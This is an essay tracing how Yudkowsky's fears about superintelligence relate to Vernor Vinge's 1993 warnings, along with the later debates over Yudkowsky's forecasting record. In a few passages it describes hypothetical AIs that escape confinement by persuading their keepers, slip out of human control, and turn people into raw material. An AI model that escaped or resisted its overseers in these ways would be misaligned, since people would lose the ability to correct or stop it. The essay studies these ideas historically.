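Yudkowsky later stated the thesis more broadly. In the version the economist Bryan Caplan quotes, intelligence can serve any compact goal, AIs are "not automatically nice", and moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the rest too full of jargon to be sure about, and assumed that it all meant roughly the same. But the claims are not equivalent, because a machine that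 makes paperclips may never form a sincere moral judgement, so it could exist even if internalism were true.

The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Someone can accept it and still expect nearly every AI to be kind, because its builders will want kindness and work hard to produce it. To predict disaster, one also has to argue that they will fail. Yudkowsky does so in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he describes safe designs as a very small target among all the possible ones. A small target does not by itself mean that builders will miss. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes because they know how to aim for the few that do. Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 that he did not know how to aim for a safe AI, and that he had seen nobody else who did.

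## Were Vinge's dangers inherited or worked out again?

By 2004 Yudkowsky feared most of what Vinge had warned about in his 1993 essay. He had known the essay for years and may have been persuaded by it, but the similarity is poor evidence of that, since two people can reach the same conclusion by different arguments. The table therefore lists each danger separately, with the argument that revived it. The evidence for the early years comes mainly from Yudkowsky's posts and plans, so the middle column describes him better than it describes singularitarians in general.

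| Vinge's warning in 1993 | What Yudkowsky did with it, 1996 to 2000 | What he argued after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prevent the Singularity | Kept it, unless a war killed everyone first, and made it a reason to hurry | Somebody will build a powerful AI, and careless builders have the easier task |
| Humans will lose control | Kept the prediction but welcomed the result | A machine will protect whatever goals it has, including bad ones |
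| Confinement will fail | Ignored it when planning the final run | Designers should assume that nobody can constrain the AI by force |
| Built-in rules will not be enough | Kept the conclusion, for a new reason | Rules come too late if the AI does not want to be Friendly |
| Humanity may die out | Moved the fear to nanotechnology | A machine with an indifferent goal will use people as raw material |
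| The future becomes unpredictable | Kept it, except that he predicted the Powers' ethics | A machine's goals make some outcomes predictable |

### What happened to each danger

Yudkowsky never stopped believing that somebody would create a superintelligence if humanity lasted long enough. He gave a reason in an essay he last updated in 1999, which Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes at length. He wrote that human history has two "attractors", superintelligence and extinction, and must eventually reach one of them, however many wars and recoveries come first. If each year brings a 2 per cent chance of superintelligence and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, superintelligence comes first with probability 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. Halving both yearly chances leaves that figure unchanged, so on this view a general slowdown achieves nothing.

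After 2002 the calculation looked different, because a superintelligence could itself cause the extinction. If only one superintelligence in ten would be safe, the chance of a good outcome in the same example falls to one in fifteen. Time spent improving the one in ten is then no longer wasted. But Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone could delay AI by much. In the mid-2010s the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. According to Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he replied that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. Vinge had written much the same about governments in deadly fear. Yudkowsky seems to have inherited this view, although Vinge relied on competition between builders, and the argument about attractors requires only time.

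Yudkowsky also kept Vinge's prediction that people would lose control, but after 2000 he changed his opinion of the result. Vinge had argued from relative power that machines would no more take orders from humans than humans do from rabbits. Yudkowsky later argued from the machine's goals, and he combined the two arguments in his interview with Horgan. He said that a machine able to take people apart for their atoms has no need to cooperate with them, whatever they do, which is close to Vinge's point about rabbits. He added that such a machine would neither love nor hate anyone but could find another use for the atoms, a motive that Vinge never supplied.

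Vinge's and Yudkowsky's views ended up closest on confinement. Yudkowsky later defended the claim that a superintelligence could persuade its keepers to let it out, and the prisoner in Vinge's essay had also escaped by giving advice. But anyone who imagines a prisoner far cleverer than the guards will probably think of this kind of escape, so the similarity does not prove that Yudkowsky got the idea from the essay.

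Vinge and Yudkowsky both rejected built-in rules throughout, but for different reasons. Vinge's reason was competition between builders. Yudkowsky's reasons changed several times but always concerned how rules would interact with the machine's own goals. Competition is not prominent among them, which suggests that he did not take the conclusion from Vinge.

The argument about extinction changed the most. In January 2000 Yudkowsky feared that nanoweapons could cause it, and by 2004 he feared that an AI with a badly chosen goal could. Vinge's essay is a very unlikely source for the second argument, because it does not explain how a machine's goal could lead to everyone's death.

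Unlike Vinge's other dangers, unpredictability was an idea Yudkowsky started with and later had to relax. Under a strict version of the limit, nobody can predict an agent more intelligent than they are, which would rule out confident fears as well as confident hopes. In 1996 Yudkowsky applied it to everything except morality. His later theory required a looser version, in the way that a weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. He told Horgan that he tentatively expected many possible superintelligences to want matter and energy, because these are useful for very different final goals, though he allowed for exceptions. The strict limit would rule out even this tentative claim, so Yudkowsky had to give up part of Vinge's position to share Vinge's alarm.

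### The case for rediscovery

Yudkowsky explains the change without appealing to Vinge. He says he first wanted a fallback goal for Brian Atkins's sake, then moved to the theory of supergoals, and finally to the idea of an optimization process. The surviving documents fit this order reasonably well.

Each of these steps concerns what a machine aims at and how it came to have that aim, and Vinge's essay analyses neither. If Yudkowsky had reread it in 2002, he would have found the claim that humans could not control a superintelligence, which he already believed, and only analogies to suggest that this was bad. His reason to think that a brilliant mind could pursue something worthless had to come from somewhere else.

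The details of the two men's fears also differ. Editors of old manuscripts look for shared oddities to tell whether one scribe copied another, because two scribes can easily write the same correct word but rarely make the same strange mistake. Vinge's oddest fear was that superior minds would keep minds like ours for routine work. In a conference talk twelve years later, he still thought it very likely that "plenty of unpleasant jobs" would remain for creatures of about human intelligence (Vinge 2005). Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would have no jobs for such creatures, since it would presumably build better tools from their atoms. The theory of Friendly AI also gives no important place to the elite of amplified humans that one of Vinge's early readers found sinister.

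This comparison counts against direct copying, but not against a more general influence. Yudkowsky could have absorbed from Vinge the idea that superintelligence was dangerous, set it aside for several years and then found his own reasons to believe it. His accounts from 2008 could not show whether this happened, since people often forget where an idea came from, and the posts could show it only if he had named his source.

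### The case for inheritance

Yudkowsky had seen Vinge's warnings, since his 1999 FAQ quoted the lines about the end of the human era, but he read them as good news.

Other people also raised the moral question with Yudkowsky, including Damien Sullivan in 1996 and Samantha Atkins in 2000. Dan Fabulich's 1999 objection, about people's own goals, is very close to the point from which Yudkowsky's reversal began the next year. Yudkowsky didn't work the problem out alone, though he was the one who turned it into a research programme.

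The most important contribution here was Nick Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge's concept, in which he imagined a superintelligence that wanted only to make park benches. The central idea of the later theory therefore came up in a discussion of Vinge, although Vinge had not proposed it. Yudkowsky argued with Bostrom about goals in early 1999, so he had encountered this idea more than three years before he accepted all its consequences.

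Yudkowsky's later argument also depends on premises he took from Vinge and kept. A traffic system with a badly chosen goal is a nuisance if its owners can switch it off and correct it. The mistake becomes fatal only if the system is far more intelligent than its owners, improves faster than they can react and cannot be stopped. Vinge had argued for all three premises in 1993. Yudkowsky added that such a system's goals would be wrong unless somebody chose them with great care.

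Singularitarians therefore worked out their reason for fear themselves but inherited much of the rest from Vinge. Yudkowsky inherited the ideas of a runaway, a loss of control and the futility of prevention. He may also have inherited the idea that confinement would fail, though he ignored it when it mattered most to his plans. He and his critics worked out the argument for expecting extinction themselves, and that argument made the inherited premises a reason for fear rather than hope. This step took the longest, so the whole change can't be described as a return to Vinge.

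### Vinge as the prophet of the unknowable

Yudkowsky later gave Vinge a much narrower place in the history of the idea. He divided thinking about the Singularity into three schools. LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, summarises them in its entry on the term.

| School | Representative | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Ray Kurzweil | Information technology improves exponentially, so people can project its future |
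| Event Horizon | Vernor Vinge | Once minds surpass ours, we can no longer imagine what follows |
| Intelligence Explosion | I. J. Good | A mind that improves itself gets better at improving itself |

The first two schools conflict. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extends his curves through the arrival of superhuman intelligence and dates the Singularity to 2045, while Vinge held that our models stop working at that point. The second and third are easier to combine, and Vinge had combined them in his essay, but the division into schools credits the idea of runaway growth in intelligence to Good and leaves Vinge with only the unpredictability.

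LessWrong's entry says that the site mostly uses "Singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. It mentions that Vinge thought the future unknowable, but not that he had written about confinement, rules or extinction. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gives him little more than a mention in its glossary. This may be because Yudkowsky did not regard Vinge as a source for the dangers, or because he thought Vinge too well known among his readers to need a reference.

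Vinge partly earned this reputation by leaving out his warnings when he summed up his position in 1998. Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word "Singularity", telling Horgan that people had given it too many incompatible meanings.

### What Vinge thought later

Vinge's later talks about the Singularity do not show him growing more frightened of it. In April 2005 he described four scenarios to a conference of computer specialists. In the first, a failure of semiconductor technology brings civilisation down. In the second, hardware progress levels off and programmers live with old software for ever. The third is the Singularity, and the fourth is a state that can enforce its laws everywhere through computers. Vinge called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters".

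That phrase does not mean he expected it to go well. The same slides list "nightmare analogies", above all our treatment of animals. He thought a hard takeoff sounded nightmarish, but hoped a soft one might leave time to plan and "to create good feeling with the new entities". He meant that people might influence the new minds by getting on with them during the transition, which differs from designing their goals beforehand. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument implies that good relations with an AI that is still weak reveal little about how it will behave when it no longer needs anybody.

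Vinge came close to the problem of goal design in one passage of the 2005 talk. He predicted that near the Singularity some very large software projects would have vague or incomplete specifications, though the customers would be sure they could recognise success. Programming might come to resemble evolution, or training and teaching. He asked whether people should trust such software with their lives. The programmers in Yudkowsky's smiling-face story also believe they can recognise success, and they are wrong about what the machine has learned. But Vinge's slides treat this as a software engineering problem and do not connect it with what a superhuman mind would want.

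In a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) repeated that he considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and that we could no more imagine events after it than a flatworm could imagine opera. He then described the opposite possibility, an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever learns to write the necessary software and ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wander about asking where the Singularity is. He thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might be worse without the Singularity, because the danger of nuclear war would remain. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, as Yudkowsky had in January 2000 in case nanotechnology came first.

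By then Vinge and Yudkowsky had nearly reversed positions. Vinge ranked the Singularity above the likely alternatives and spoke of extinction mostly in connection with war and natural disaster, while Yudkowsky had come to believe that an AI built without a solution to Friendliness would kill everyone. Growing alarm on Vinge's part does not explain why Yudkowsky became more afraid between 2000 and 2004.

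### What people make of the early mistake

Yudkowsky has sometimes heard his old belief from other people. Horgan told him in an interview that he liked to think superintelligent beings would be non-violent, because they would realise that violence is stupid, and asked whether this was naive. "I think so," Yudkowsky answered. He thinks an action can be stupid given what somebody wants, but a final goal cannot be stupid unless the mind that holds it has further standards for judging it. He did not mention in his reply that he had once thought otherwise.

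He allowed that the old belief might be true. If moral understanding does motivate every sufficiently advanced mind, he said, all the work of his institute was unnecessary, and the money could have bought mosquito nets. He thought this improbable, and thought it equally improbable that AI would never run away or that today's methods of control would keep working. But he accepted that these were questions of fact, which nobody could settle by asking what sort of person held each belief.

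Garfinkel's post is the best-known attempt to use Yudkowsky's early career against his present opinions. He wrote it in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time, because Yudkowsky had a record of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

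Two of Garfinkel's examples come from the years covered here. The first is the forecast of deadly nanotechnology by 2010. The second is the Institute's best guess in 2001 that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also quotes a promise in Flare's documentation that the language would solve problems no other programming language realistically could. He acknowledges that he picked the bad predictions, that a fuller survey would look better, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast.

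Garfinkel's examples do not include the belief in default morality. He mentions that Yudkowsky has written about his early mistakes, but describes that writing as an explanation of why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI, and complains that it does not deal with the failed forecasts. Leaving out the moral belief is odd, because it bears more directly on Garfinkel's question. A forecast about nanotechnology tests someone's judgement of chemistry and engineering. The 1996 belief was about what a superintelligence will do if nobody designs its goals, which is the question on which Yudkowsky now asks people to take him seriously, and he has been very confident of two opposite answers to it, at least one of which was wrong.

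The same episode also supports Yudkowsky's defenders. He changed his mind before any machine had failed or any forecast date had passed, so he found the mistake by argument. He then described it in public, in more embarrassing detail than any critic had. One defender replied to Garfinkel that readers can attack these old views only because Yudkowsky wrote them down, and that someone who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust. The defender also compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay, and pointed out that the Institute had called its dates "only a guess" that depended on funding.

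Garfinkel later rejected the comparison with a school essay, observing that few people of that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He is right that the belief had unusual consequences. Yudkowsky's self-correction shows that he can change his mind about something fundamental, but it is a weaker defence because it took years. Sullivan, Bostrom and Fabulich had made most of the necessary objections by March 1999, and Yudkowsky did not fully apply them to his own plans until about 2002.

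Researchers also disagreed about how much Yudkowsky's overconfidence matters. Commenting on Garfinkel's post, Richard Ngo wrote that anyone who breaks new ground will have some failures, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He proposed keeping Yudkowsky's ideas and discounting his confidence. If Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 per cent, someone who halves his figure and gives it 30 per cent weight arrives at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. That only doubles the value of funding the research, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

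Rohin Shah answered that the numbers can matter far more. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, a figure he had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, then preventing an extinction by plague helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, it helps in half of them. A funder who adopted the higher figure would abandon work that a more moderate pessimist would pay for. In the January 2000 plan, Yudkowsky's near-certainty about what a superintelligence would do similarly allowed him to neglect almost everything except speed.

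Yudkowsky has mostly declined to use his past to argue about other people's forecasts. In his dialogue about predictions of AI, a character brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a seed AI in 2020 and a nanowar before 2015. Yudkowsky, speaking as himself, says he dislikes people who make a mistake and then argue that nobody else could do better. But he defends the teenager for having been plainly wrong in a way he could notice, instead of hiding behind wide and dignified ranges. Naming a date makes a failed forecast visible, but the belief in default morality had no date attached, so only argument could show that it was wrong.

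"Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), goes from Good through Vinge and the Extropians to Kurzweil, who expects the minds that emerge from the Singularity to have "great respect for their biological heritage". Becker calls this the most contentious of Kurzweil's claims among his intellectual successors, and in the last paragraph introduces Yudkowsky as the man who fears the opposite. The chapter does not say that Yudkowsky once shared Kurzweil's hope. The word "successors" is also doubtful, since Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, nine years before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Horgan made a similar assumption in 2008, when he interviewed Yudkowsky as a disciple of Kurzweil, and he admits that the conversation went badly.

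Becker's more useful criticism concerns the premises that Yudkowsky never gave up. Becker challenges the idea of runaway improvement with a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, who found that investment in semiconductor research had to grow eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep chips improving at a constant rate. All those researchers were human, so the figure doesn't show what faster minds would achieve, but it does show that the work gets harder, which the calculation in "Staring into the Singularity" left out.

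Becker also attacks the idea that technology follows a fixed course. He writes that Moore's law was a decision by computer industry executives, who had to plan and pay for every step, and that talk of inevitability excuses them from responsibility for the results. He is writing about Kurzweil, but Vinge and Yudkowsky made similar claims. Vinge's argument from competition explains why one company or state would not stop alone, but it leaves open whether competitors could agree to stop together.
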